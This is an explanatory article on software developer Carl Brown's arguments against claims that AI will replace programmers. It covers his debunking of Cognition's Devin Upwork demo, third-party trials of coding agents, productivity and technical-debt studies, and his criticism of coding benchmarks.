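# Carl Brown on whether AI will replace software developers

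## Who is Carl Brown, and which claims about the end of programming did Brown answer?

Carl Brown is a software developer who runs Internet of Bugs, a YouTube channel about programming careers, software quality and artificial intelligence. Since March 2024, Brown has argued there and in a newsletter against executives and journalists who expect AI to make programmers unnecessary within a few years. Brown doesn't dispute that the tools are useful, but questions how much of a programmer's job they can take on and how far to trust predictions from people with something to sell.

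Brown had worked as a developer for more than 37 years, at Amazon, IBM, Sun Microsystems and various startups, according to the programming-education nonprofit freeCodeCamp, which interviewed Brown in early 2026. According to Proof News' *Is AI Going to Replace Software Engineers?*, Brown started the Internet of Bugs channel because Brown's child, who was studying computer science, worried that AI would make the field obsolete before a career in it had begun. In the description of the oldest video listed on the channel, posted on 4 March 2024, Brown wrote that neither AI nor layoffs was the biggest problem facing software professionals that year (Internet of Bugs, 2024). Much of the channel has still been about AI. By late 2025 it had 53 videos and about 86,000 subscribers. In its most-watched video, with about 540,000 views, Brown attacked a demonstration of Devin, which its maker advertised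 as the first AI software engineer.

Two kinds of tool come up throughout the argument. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate text, including program code. It predicts, piece by piece, what should follow the text so far. Because its training text includes a lot of published code, it can turn a request in plain English into a working program, but someone still has to copy that program into place, run it and find out what broke. A coding agent is an LLM with tools such as a code editor and a command line, which let it carry out a programming task in many steps. It can open and change files, run the program, read any error message and try again. In early 2024, most programmers who used AI used a chatbot or an autocomplete feature, and agents were just becoming available.

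Brown uses these tools. In the *Internet of Bugs Newsletter* of 24 March 2025, Brown (2025) called "vibe coding" (prompting an AI until a program seems to work, without reading the code) "fantastic" for writing spikes. A spike is a quick experimental program that a developer writes to learn how something works and then throws away. Brown prompts until the prototype does the right thing, then takes the code apart to see how it works, rebuilds the relevant pieces in the real project and discards the rest. A week earlier, Brown had written that vibe coding is a bad idea for anything that has to run more than once.

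### Huang in Dubai

The best-known claim of the period came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train and run most large AI models. At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2024, Huang was asked what people should learn and how they should educate their children, according to theodp's post on the forum Slashdot, *Nvidia CEO Says Kids Shouldn't Learn To Code*. He answered that for ten or fifteen years nearly everyone on such a stage had called it vital for children to learn computer science, and that the truth was "almost exactly the opposite". According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says kids shouldn't learn to code*, he argued that the industry's job is to build computers "such that nobody has to program", because the programming language will be human language. "Everybody in the world is now a programmer", he said, and people could put the time they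 saved into biology, education, manufacturing or farming.

The headline "kids shouldn't learn to code" is a fair summary of that advice, but in the clip that circulated, Huang did not say that software companies would stop employing engineers, and set no date. Huang closed by calling it vital to "upskill everyone", since people would still need to know how and when to use the AI. TechSpot traced the idea to a talk at Berkeley a year earlier, in which Huang said that "literally everyone" could now program a computer. Crouse (2024) reported in *NVIDIA GTC 2024* that Huang returned to the point a month after Dubai, saying that the computer's job is "to not require C++ to be useful". C++ is a widely used and notoriously difficult programming language.

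Tom's Hardware quoted an immediate objection from the industry analyst Patrick Moorhead. Moorhead had heard for more than 30 years that one product or another would kill coding, yet there were still too few programmers. Moorhead expected AI to make programming accessible to more people, as desktop publishing did for design.

Between 4 and 16 March 2024, Brown posted two videos that look like replies, "'AI' won't replace all programmers. We've heard this before." and "Could AI replace all programmers in 5 years?" The first sounds a lot like Moorhead. The second takes up a five-year deadline that Huang never gave, so Brown may have been answering another forecaster. Neither title names Huang, and it is unclear whether either video was a reply to his remarks in Dubai.

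Under a video of 16 March, Brown wrote on Internet of Bugs (2024) that a software engineer's primary function "is not just writing the code", and that AI code generators cannot replace that function. Brown added that "AI" here meant LLMs of the present and near future, that human-level general AI did not exist, and that Brown seriously doubted it would arrive soon. This caveat makes Brown's claim more careful than the claim in the video's title that such jobs can "NEVER" go to a coding AI, but also harder to test, because "near future" has no end date.

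Huang and Brown could both be right, because Huang was talking about who needs to learn to write code, and Brown about what an engineer is for. In that case, the world would have plenty of software engineers who rarely type code.

### Garman and Tan

Brown responded to two more executives by name in the newsletter issue of 7 April 2025. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, had told the company's software engineers in August 2024 to learn new skills and warned that AI could replace their coding work within two years. Brown thought the story was "less about if AI can code and more about Amazon's attitude toward its employees" and grouped it with a recent video about Amazon and "bossware", software that employers use to monitor staff.

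Brown had worked at Amazon, and he may well be right about how a large employer talks to its workers. But that doesn't rebut Garman's forecast, because an employer can be cold towards its engineers and still be correct about the technology. The forecast was also narrower than the headlines around it, since it concerned coding work and came with advice to retrain. Its two-year period ended in August 2026.

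Garry Tan heads Y Combinator, which takes small stakes in very young companies and coaches them through their first months. In March 2025 Tan told CNBC that AI had written 95% of the code at about a quarter of Y Combinator's current startups. Brown's first response was that Tan most plausibly meant the founders had used an editor in which an LLM completes lines as the programmer types, which "sounds far less impressive". Brown admitted to not knowing whether Tan meant that.

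The second response is much better, and it doesn't depend on what Tan meant. How fast a company writes its code doesn't show whether the code is good. Slightly more than half of Y Combinator's companies are still alive after ten years, according to figures that Brown cited, which gives a baseline for judging the companies with 95% AI-written code. Brown guessed that they would do worse, and was "really curious to see how it turns out".

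This prediction can be tested against a number, which is more than most people on either side of the argument had offered. But a ten-year survival rate takes ten years to collect. Startups also mostly fail for reasons that have little to do with their code, such as a product nobody wants or running out of money, so even a clear drop in survival would be hard to attribute to AI. The only early evidence Brown offered was a news story about one vibe-coded recipe app, launched by a Y Combinator partner, that gave users instructions for cyanide ice cream. Brown did not address the contrary claim in the CNBC headline he was answering, which called these startups the fastest growing and most profitable in the fund's history.

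Tan could also answer Brown by pointing to Brown's own practice. Brown is happy to let AI write a spike because nobody will have to maintain it. A startup's first product is often a similar quick attempt to find out whether anyone will pay, and if nobody does, the quality of the code stops mattering. It matters again if the product succeeds and customers begin to depend on it. Under Brown's rule, the founders would then take the code apart and rebuild it properly, but Tan's 95% figure doesn't show whether they do.

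### Why such claims spread

Brown's explanation starts with the audience. Executives talk to investors, and investors like to hear that costs will fall. In the issue of 17 March 2025 Brown picked out a Reuters report that JPMorgan's engineers had become 10% to 20% more productive with a coding assistant, and asked what the bank could have measured. Brown's own definition of a programmer's efficiency was:

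(tasks accomplished − technical debt incurred) / time elapsed

Technical debt is the future work that hasty or poor code creates for the people who maintain it. Time is easy to measure, and developers can roughly estimate the size of a task, but technical debt is harder to measure. Someone would have to trace every later bug back to the code that caused it and add up the hours of repair, and Brown had never seen anyone attempt that thoroughly. JPMorgan could not have done so, because its engineers had not used the assistant long enough for the bugs to surface. Brown concluded that the figure was probably "investor-directed happy talk", and he said the same of the oil company BP's statement that it needed 70% fewer coders.

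The argument about measurement is sound and applies to nearly every productivity figure that companies published in those years, but it doesn't show that the gain was false. Leaving out technical debt overstates the gain from AI only if AI-assisted code creates more debt than the code people would otherwise have written. Brown expected it would, but that claim needs separate evidence.

Brown also answered people who repeated or spread the claims. Avlok Kohli, who runs the startup-funding platform AngelList, said on a podcast about investing that every software company is now an AI company. Brown accepted that it looks that way to an investor, but noticed that most of the reposts had dropped the investing context. When the Chinese agent Manus appeared in March 2025, many YouTubers titled their videos with the claim that it was "OVER". Brown was harshest about Kevin Roose, a technology columnist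 at the *New York Times*, who had written admiringly about vibe coding and then, on 14 March 2025, published "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready". Brown compared passages from that column with Roose's 2022 guide to cryptocurrency. In both, Roose observes that people in San Francisco talk constantly about something the rest of the country has barely heard of, presents the conclusion as one reached slowly, after doubts or long reporting, and promises a transformation. Brown thought AI hype was following the crypto "playbook", often with the same people running it.

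The two articles are clearly alike, which is a decent reason to discount Roose's enthusiasm as evidence. But the likeness is very little evidence about AI itself, because a columnist could be wrong in only one of two similar articles. The comparison also fits awkwardly with Brown's newsletter of a week later, which called vibe coding for spikes "quite a timesaver". Even if the AI coverage was flawed, Brown by then had a regular use for the product.

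Brown had hoped that the hype would correct itself. In 2024 Brown predicted that OpenAI's GPT-5 would not come out any time soon, and expected the delay to make people think again. In May 2025 Brown wrote on Internet of Bugs (2025) that the first half had come true and the second had not. The links under that video lead to a fresh round of executives' statements, from Salesforce and Microsoft among others. (OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.)

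### The executives' side

Huang has an interest in promoting AI. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that the more AI grows, and the fewer restrictions governments place on it, the more chips Nvidia can sell. But Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that it would be inaccurate to call Huang's story merely self-serving, because Huang is "genuinely a techno-optimist". Incentives are a reason to check a claim, but they don't determine whether it is true. Brown has incentives too, since his biggest audience came from a debunking.

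Huang does at least run Nvidia on the same beliefs. *'Are you insane?'* (Smith, 2025) describes a staff meeting in November 2025 at which Huang scolded managers who had told their teams to use less AI. He wanted AI to automate every task it could, and told staff, "I promise you, you will have work to do." Nvidia had hired several thousand people that quarter, and Huang thought it was still about 10,000 short. This suggests that Nvidia still expects to need engineers, but it is weak evidence about programmers in general, because a company in the middle of a chip boom would be hiring anyway.

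Huang's view on typing code has not changed since Dubai, but his advice to young people has. PC Gamer quotes him as certain that no programmer of the future will "be able to hold their own typing by themselves". Yet in the spring of 2026 he warned that if predictions of an AI apocalypse persuaded graduates not to become software engineers, and the United States then needed more of them than ever, "that's hurtful". Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, explains his reasoning. Huang distinguishes a job's task from its purpose. In software engineering, the task is coding and the purpose is solving problems and noticing new needs, and AI takes over only the task. He also argues that the amount of code the world wants is not fixed. He thinks it needs a trillion lines where others assume a billion a day, so cheaper code means more projects and more engineers. Economists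 call this the Jevons paradox, after the observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. By June, according to Business Today's *Complete Nonsense…* (2026), Huang was calling the fear that AI would replace programmers "complete nonsense" and citing data from the code-hosting site GitHub that showed the number of code changes had nearly tripled.

This can be reconciled with what Huang said in Dubai: children needn't learn to write code, and the country needs engineers who direct machines that write it. As advice to a teenager, though, the two statements conflict. A student who took Huang's suggestion in 2024 and chose biology over computer science is close to the person he was worried about two years later. Both statements also suited Nvidia, since Huang made the first when the company was selling what AI could do and the second when the public had begun to fear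 it.

Brown had made roughly the same distinction between task and purpose in text under a video in March 2024. In April 2024, on Internet of Bugs (2024), Brown also predicted more work for programmers, though for a gloomier reason. Brown expected AI to make developers more productive, but thought there would be far more code to test and that the code would be worse.

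## What did Brown find when testing AI coding tools?

In April 2024, Brown critiqued a company's demonstration of the coding agent Devin. Over the next year and a half, he gave programming tasks to a series of chatbots and agents and examined what they produced. The Devin case is the best documented because other people also checked the demonstration and a research lab later used the product for a month.

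### Devin's Upwork job

The startup Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu (2024), called it "a tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions. Devin had a command line, a code editor and a web browser. According to Wu, it could learn an unfamiliar technology from a blog post, build and publish a whole app, and find and fix bugs on its own. Cognition had also tried giving it real jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, "and it could do those too!" Wu reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems it attempted in a benchmark drawn from real software projects. This was seven times the previous best, but it left about six in seven unsolved.

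The Upwork claim came with a video called "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle", according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*. In it, Devin writes and debugs code to run a computer vision model, then compiles a report on the results. Cognition promised in the video's description that viewers could watch Devin get paid for doing work.

The client had asked for detailed instructions for running the models in an existing code repository on EC2, a computer rented by the hour from Amazon's cloud service, along with an estimate for the work. He was a computer vision engineer who appears on YouTube as Felipe, and he had failed to get the various pieces of software to work together. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* gives the wording of the job. Cognition gave Devin only the opening sentence, about running the models,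 and told it to "figure it out", leaving out the sentence that said what the client wanted to receive.

Devin therefore wrote code but no instructions. That was mostly Cognition's fault, since Devin never received the request for them. But a good freelancer given such a vague brief would have asked what the client expected, and Wu had advertised Devin as a teammate that works through design choices with its user.

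Brown's most damaging discovery was that the error Devin debugs in the video was its own. The video shows Devin tracking down and fixing an error in a file, and a viewer would naturally assume that the fault was in the client's repository. Brown looked for the file there and did not find it, because Devin had written the file itself.

The job also needed very little new code. The repository came with a README, a file that explains how to use the code, and Brown found that its instructions still worked after he changed one line. Devin drew up a long plan, wrote its own scripts and ticked off the steps, which made the job look much harder than it was. Some of its work was odd. It wrote its own low-level loop for reading a file instead of using Python's standard library properly, and it ran a command that took the first five lines of a file and then needlessly took the last five of those.

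Brown took about half an hour to do what the client had actually asked for. The timestamps in Devin's log ran for many hours, into the next day, although the video made the work look quick. The two times aren't quite comparable, because Devin may have spent some of those hours waiting for a program to finish or a person to answer. A slow agent can also be worth having if it is cheap and needs no attention, but somebody would have had to read all of Devin's unnecessary code before relying on it.

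Brown gave Devin some credit. In the title of a March video, he called it "really cool", though not a software engineer. Tangermann's *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* quotes his April analysis, in which he called what Devin did "kind of impressive". He objected to the context, in which people were saying that Devin was taking jobs off Upwork and doing them, and the company was promising a video of Devin being paid, which he called "just a lie".

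The description was false, whether or not the person at Cognition who wrote it knew that. Brown has good grounds for saying so, and for disputing the broader claim that Devin "could do" real Upwork jobs, since in the example Cognition chose, Devin did a different job from the one requested. Devansh, a machine learning engineer cited by 80 Level, also noticed "road damage" in the search box, a sign that Cognition had searched for a suitable task. This is normal for a promotional video, but it means that even a flawless performance would have been weak evidence of how Devin handles the average job.

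Devin created the bug it fixed, but this doesn't count heavily against it. Programmers spend much of their time fixing errors they have just made, and an agent that couldn't do so would never finish a long task. Cognition misled viewers by letting them think Devin had fixed someone else's code, which is harder because the programmer must first work out what the author intended.

It isn't clear that Cognition ever answered Brown's points. Two years later, Wu told TechCrunch that the company had "never thought of this as replacing humans", according to Hong's report in the Korean outlet DigitalToday. The launch post partly supports Wu's claim, since it said Devin would free engineers for more interesting problems. But it also called the product a software engineer and ended with a section headed "Hire Devin".

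The following year, the makers of the agent Manus said it had solved problems on the freelance sites Upwork and Fiverr. Brown (2025) wrote in the newsletter that they were "smart enough" not to claim it got paid, and hadn't posted a video that somebody could examine for flaws. The one example he found was a script to convert a data file into a spreadsheet, a job worth $10. Manus hadn't bid for or won the job, and Brown saw no attempt in the video to check that the answers were right.

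### A month with Devin

Brown had judged Devin from a video because Cognition at first let only a select group use it. Cognition released it more widely in December 2024, at $500 a month for engineering teams. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) reported three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results from 20 tasks they gave it from their own work at Answer.AI, an AI research lab. In a footnote, they credited Brown's video with decisively debunking the Upwork demonstration.

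Their first task went very well. They asked Devin to copy data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation for both services, guided its user through the menus to set up access, and finished in about an hour. The result worked, and the task needed only a few minutes of human attention. Whitaker then used only a phone to have Devin build a tracker for the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. The third success was research on how to build a chat bot. Some of the code was wrong, but the plan was useful.

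After that, Devin mostly got stuck. The team asked it to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which Railway doesn't allow. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that didn't exist. The team scored this task as inconclusive because it was impossible. When asked to collect an author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar, Devin got lost in the structure of the web pages and never produced a list. One member of the team spent several hours on Devin's attempts to add a feature that compared a user's input with values in a database, then gave up and wrote it by hand in 90 minutes.

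Husain and colleagues said they could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work. Their own list of tasks does suggest one:

| Type of task | Tasks | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Do research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyse existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Devin did not succeed at any of the nine tasks that involved existing code. Most professional programming does involve existing code, so Devin did worse as a "software engineer" than its overall 15% success rate suggests. The result also fits what Brown saw in the Upwork video, where Devin wrote new scripts when it could have run the existing ones.

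However, the 20 tasks were a small sample of programming work, and not a random one. Even in a random sample of that size, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%. Three of the five failures at modifying a project involved nbdev, a tool for writing Python projects in interactive notebooks, which Answer.AI relies on heavily. Husain thought Devin was difficult to use because it had trouble with the lab's internal tools. Many companies have unusual tools of their own, so the test was realistic, but a team using more common ones might have had better results.

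The team had no such trouble with Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, where the developer works in small steps and can correct the model after each one. When Devin failed to upload some test data to another service, they finished the job in Cursor. Devin's independence was therefore partly to blame, because it could spend days on a bad idea before anyone stopped it. Whitaker concluded that Devin could do only tasks so small and well defined that he might as well do them himself.

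In February 2025, Brown linked to the trial and to a similar account by a Stanford researcher who builds and evaluates agents. He was "surprised by how poorly it seems to be doing", although he had done more than anyone else to lower expectations of Devin.

### A dozen questions for five models

Brown and Proof News tested chatbots in 2024. Brown used Proof News's software to send each of a dozen questions to five models at once: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. Some questions required recent knowledge of coding, some had more than one good solution, and some required planning.

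The models did badly at debugging a short piece of code that cropped and resized an image. They also did badly at estimating the size of tasks. Four of the five estimated that a simple photo browser would be as much work to build as a replica of TikTok. A photo browser shows the pictures in a folder, and one programmer can write a basic version in a few days. A copy of TikTok needs at least accounts, video uploads, streaming and a recommendation system. Developers need to recognize such differences to give clients prices and managers completion dates. Across the test, the models tended to give generic answers when Brown wanted a solution or plan for the particular job.

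Proof News concluded that the models fell short of what one would expect of a human software engineer, but acknowledged that the sample was small and that updates might change how the models performed. It also acknowledged that the questions were restricted to ones that a person who doesn't code would be likely to understand, which left out most of what professionals do. A dozen questions to five models gives about 60 answers, and the striking result about TikTok comes from five of them. The test also didn't measure how human developers would have done on the same questions, and developers are notoriously bad at estimating the size of their own projects.

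The conclusion was reasonable for the models of the time, but the test was too small to establish it. The test is more useful as a set of examples. The estimation question is the most interesting of them, because coding benchmarks mostly score finished code, and a model could do well on them without estimating how long a task would take.

### Brown's later comparisons

Brown continued testing, but these results are much harder to use. According to the video list of Internet of Bugs, he had four AIs build an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in Python. He then ran a preliminary test of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, and later compared it with its smaller successor, o3-mini, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2025 he compared coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a video titled with a question about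 whether the code was any good.

Neither the titles nor Brown's newsletter from early 2025 shows how he worded the tasks, how he scored the code or which model won. For the o1 video, he promises a comparison with "previous model test videos", so he probably reused some earlier tasks. If he did, that was good practice, because repeating a task is the simplest way to see whether a new model has improved.

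An HTTP server is in one way an easy test for an LLM, because public standards define exactly what it must do and programmers have published many examples to imitate. Brown had a low opinion of such tests, and in February 2025 he dismissed OpenAI's boasts about competitive programming because solving puzzles "doesn't make a good developer". Building a server is closer to real work than solving a puzzle, since several parts must work together, but success would not show that a model could handle somebody else's old, badly documented program.

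### Which findings still hold?

Brown's criticism of the Upwork video still holds however much Devin has improved since, because Cognition described the video falsely in 2024. The findings about what models could and couldn't do have become outdated much faster, especially those about debugging.

In his newsletter of 10 February 2025, Brown recalled his surprise that the code Devin "debugged" was its own. He had thought it "perfectly reasonable" that an LLM ought to be able to debug actual code, but so far he hadn't heard of one that did it very well. The following month he linked to a study that partly explained this. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* tested models on completing code of a kind in which programmers often make mistakes, and found that 44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to historical bugs that programmers had since fixed. Brown took this to mean that where much of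 the code on the internet is wrong, it is a coin flip whether the model gets it right.

That study was about writing code, and a model that copies a common mistake while writing could still catch it later, when a test fails. But other evidence from the period supports Brown on finding bugs too. In a 2025 talk published by AI Engineer, the chief executive of Bismuth, a company that makes a coding agent, said that agents found few of the bugs in a program and raised many false alarms. He put the true-positive rate of Devin and Cursor below 10%, which seems to mean that fewer than one in ten of the bugs they reported were real. The figure came from a benchmark that Bismuth, which competes with both products, had released the day before, so the exact number is somewhat suspect. But Husain and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they asked Devin to check a program of under 700 lines for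 security flaws. It found some real ones and made up others.

By late 2026 Brown's remark no longer described the best models. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which they could hardly do without fixing many errors along the way. They have also found serious flaws in widely used software. A bug in image-cropping code is much easier to handle than this work. Brown did say "so far", and he was probably right about the models he knew, but the remark is now out of date as a claim about the technology's limits.

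One reason for the change may be that agents can check their suspicions. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu recommends fuzzing, a method in which one program feeds another huge numbers of random or malformed inputs until something breaks. A sceptic who tried this with Anthropic's Claude, after Luu had written about it on social media, immediately found several classes of bugs, though one person's experience is thin evidence for how well the method works in general. Fuzzing deals with much of the false-alarm problem, because a reproducible crash is much better evidence than a model's opinion that a line looks wrong. Luu also reports that a workflow with heavy testing and no human review of the code gave much higher quality than any review-based workflow he had seen. He admits to a bias, because he spent his first ten years of work at a company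 whose testing methods happen to suit LLMs.

Brown's result about estimating the size of a task is harder to update. A model that can finish a day's work should estimate that a photo browser takes less work to build than TikTok. But carrying out a long task and predicting its length are different skills, and Brown's single question was never a good measure of the ability to predict length.

Fuzzing also finds only crashes and violations of rules that somebody has written down. Devin's program for the Upwork client ran and produced a report, but testing it with random inputs would not have revealed that the client had asked for instructions instead.

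## Why does Brown say that writing code is not the whole job?

Brown told Proof News that much of a developer's job, at least at a senior level, "is actually talking to people". Clients seldom give a complete description of what they need, so the developer has to find out. The developer also has to decide what to build, write the code, and keep it working for years as the business changes. On this view, a tool that writes code faster speeds up only one part of the job.

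Brown gave an example of those other stages in the newsletter of 10 March 2025, although he was writing about web services, not AI. When a website gets busy, its operators start more servers, which can overwhelm the database that all the servers share. The cloud company advises them to buy a bigger database. Most do, and then pay all year for capacity they rarely use. Brown would first ask whether every user needs the same service. The operators could give paying customers their own servers and let the free version become very slow on rare busy days. To choose, somebody has to know how often those days come and how much annoyance the free users will tolerate. An LLM can list the options, but it can't choose well until someone supplies those facts.

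In April 2025, Brown recommended "The machines are rising — but developers still hold the keys", an *MIT Technology Review* article arguing that AI would make developers' judgement more important. He said it was probably the closest he had seen to his own view. At the time, he was planning to help experienced programmers leave developer-only teams and build their own products, because he believed this would make them much better at the job. He also discussed the realities of the work in *The Truth About Software Development with Carl Brown*, an episode of Ed Zitron's Cool Zone Media podcast *Better Offline*.

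### How much time can faster coding save?

The programmer Simon Willison, an enthusiastic user of these tools, put numbers on a similar argument in 2024. He estimated that LLMs made him two to five times faster at typing code, but typing code was only about 10% of his job. If a fraction p of the work goes s times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

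Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If typing code is 10% of Willison's work, typing twice as fast makes him about 5% more productive, and typing five times as fast makes him about 9% more productive. Even if the code appeared instantly, he would be only 11% more productive.

The calculation is right, but its result depends heavily on p. Willison was describing his own job, and a junior developer who receives small, well-described tasks may spend far more of the day writing code. An agent can also read existing files, run the program and look for the cause of an error, all of which used to take up a developer's time without counting as typing. So p has probably grown since 2024, and the strength of Brown's argument depends on how much of the job AI still can't do.

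The argument also does little to show how many developers a company needs. If AI took over a third of everyone's work, two developers could do what three did before, so the company would need fewer developers unless it found more for them to build.

### Technical debt

Brown defines a programmer's efficiency as (tasks accomplished − technical debt incurred) / time elapsed. This formula adds a second reason for doubt, since fast work can create more work later. The numbers below are invented. Debt is measured in tasks, so a debt of 1 means that later repairs will take as much work as one ordinary task.

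| Invented case | Tasks | Debt | Days | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| With AI, much debt | 18 | 10 | 10 | 0.8 |
| With AI, less debt | 18 | 5 | 10 | 1.3 |

The developer finishes 80% more tasks in both AI cases, but AI makes the developer slightly less efficient in one and much more efficient in the other. The break-even point is a debt of 9. A manager who counts finished tasks would see no difference between the two cases.

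It would take much less bad code to cancel JPMorgan's claimed gain of 10% to 20% than the gain in the table. If the bank's engineers also started with ten tasks and a debt of 1, they would now finish 11 or 12 tasks, and a rise in debt to 2 or 3, respectively, would cancel the improvement. The bank's figure is therefore consistent with a real gain, no gain or a loss. But the same arithmetic weakens Brown's argument as the tools get better, because it takes a lot of bad code to cancel an 80% gain.

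The formula has gaps. It counts all debt against the developer, even the debt in a spike that is about to be thrown away. It also doesn't allow for repairs becoming easier. If next year's model can clean up this year's mess in an afternoon, the debt was smaller than it looked. The formula covers maintenance, but it leaves out talking with the client and doesn't measure whether the tasks were the right ones, so a programmer who quickly builds something the client never wanted could get an excellent score.

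Brown's main evidence that AI adds technical debt came from GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring code. Its 2025 report found a fourfold growth in "code clones", passages that duplicate other passages. In the newsletter of 24 February 2025, Brown argued that this happens because an LLM asked for a function writes a new version, with new quirks, without checking whether the project already has one. Over time the project fills up with slightly different solutions to the same problem, and a developer who fixes a bug in one has to find and fix the others.

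The explanation is plausible, particularly for the tools of that time, which often had access to only a small part of a project. The figure is weaker evidence. Duplication grew while AI tools were spreading, but that alone doesn't show that AI wrote the duplicates. GitClear also has a commercial interest in companies worrying about the quality of their code. Three weeks later, Brown dismissed another company's guide to technical debt because it defined debt as whatever that company's product measured. He could have treated GitClear with some of the same suspicion.

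### A company that doubled its output

Much better evidence came in July 2026 from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code. Others review the change before they accept, or merge, it.

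By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that rise may have had causes other than AI, so the researchers' main estimate allowed for changes that affected the whole company in a given month. It found that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

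This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI speeds up only a tenth of the job. Producing 1.46 times as much in the same hours means spending about a third less time on each pull request, but under Amdahl's law the saving can be at most a tenth if p is 0.1. Either these developers had spent far more of their time on code than Willison did, or AI was doing some of the other work too.

The quality figures were also evidence against Brown's prediction that companies relying heavily on AI-generated code would have "a lot of debt to clean up". The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

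But a team usually undoes a change because it fails soon and visibly, while technical debt tends to show up later. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and how easy the code is to maintain. They also found that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests, and could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI. In Brown's formula, repairing an old fault counts as a task accomplished, while repairing last month's AI code counts as removing technical debt. Other research cited in the same paper is mixed. In some studies AI-generated code added technical debt, but in a controlled experiment later developers found code written with AI no harder to maintain.

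The clearest cost fell on reviewers. Each had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the company coped mostly by giving the work to AI:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

So some of the time the company saved came from having people read less of the code. That may turn out fine if the AI reviewers are good. In February 2025, Brown had warned about what happens if they aren't. When an automated system meets a problem it can't handle, it tends to hand it to a human operator with little warning and little time, and people do badly in that position. A developer who approved a change without comment will be poorly prepared to repair it during an outage.

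Output also rose more in newer code, by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones. The 12% gain was too small to distinguish from no effect. The newer repositories used more modern technology too, so age may not be the whole explanation. Still, Brown would expect this result, since developers working on old systems have the most need to know why someone built things the way they did.

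### From code to finished software

A pull request is only part of a product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. This is probably the best support for Brown's central argument, because it suggests that something other than writing code holds back most of the extra output. It isn't conclusive, since a count of releases treats one small fix the same as a year's work. Downloads also depend on how much new software people want, which faster coding doesn't change.

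Some of the delay is in review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said the number of pull requests needing review had grown since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Respondents also complained about low-effort AI submissions from newcomers. These are impressions, not counts, but they are consistent with what He and colleagues measured inside one company.

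Testing may be another holdup. In April 2026, Willison said in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* that "the bottleneck has moved to testing". Brown's February 2026 interview with freeCodeCamp was titled *The ultimate dev skill is integration testing*. Integration testing means checking that separately written parts work together. Willison is enthusiastic about AI and Brown is sceptical, but their views on testing are close. Luu's experience with heavily tested, unreviewed AI code suggests that testing can be automated too, however. A person has to decide what the software should do, and AI can then do a lot of the checking.

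### Brown's case against benchmarks

Most coding benchmarks give a model a well-defined problem and run tests on its answer, so Brown thinks they skip the most important part of the job.

In February 2025, Brown criticized a clip in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ranked the company's models against the world's competitive programmers, who race to solve short, precisely stated puzzles. Altman said that OpenAI's first reasoning model had ranked around one millionth, a later one had reached the top 10,000, o3 had ranked 175th, and an internal model was at about 50th. He said OpenAI might reach first place by the end of the year. Brown called the ranking a score on an "arbitrary benchmark" that the model had trained on and that nobody had shown to correlate with business value. He thought first place would mean only that the model could look up answers faster than a person could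 write the program.

Brown was right that the ranking measured little of what software development involves. A contest puzzle comes with a complete specification, and nobody has to maintain the solution. His point about looking up answers was less convincing. Contest organisers write new puzzles, so a model needs to do more than retrieve an old solution, even if it has seen thousands of similar puzzles.

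Brown thought more highly of *SWE-Lancer* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of more than 1,400 freelance jobs from Upwork. The jobs all came from one company, Expensify, and had paid a total of $1 million. Professional programmers wrote the tests that decided whether a model had passed, and a model's score was the money that people had earned for the jobs it got right. Brown thought pay was a reasonable measure of difficulty and called the benchmark the best he had seen.

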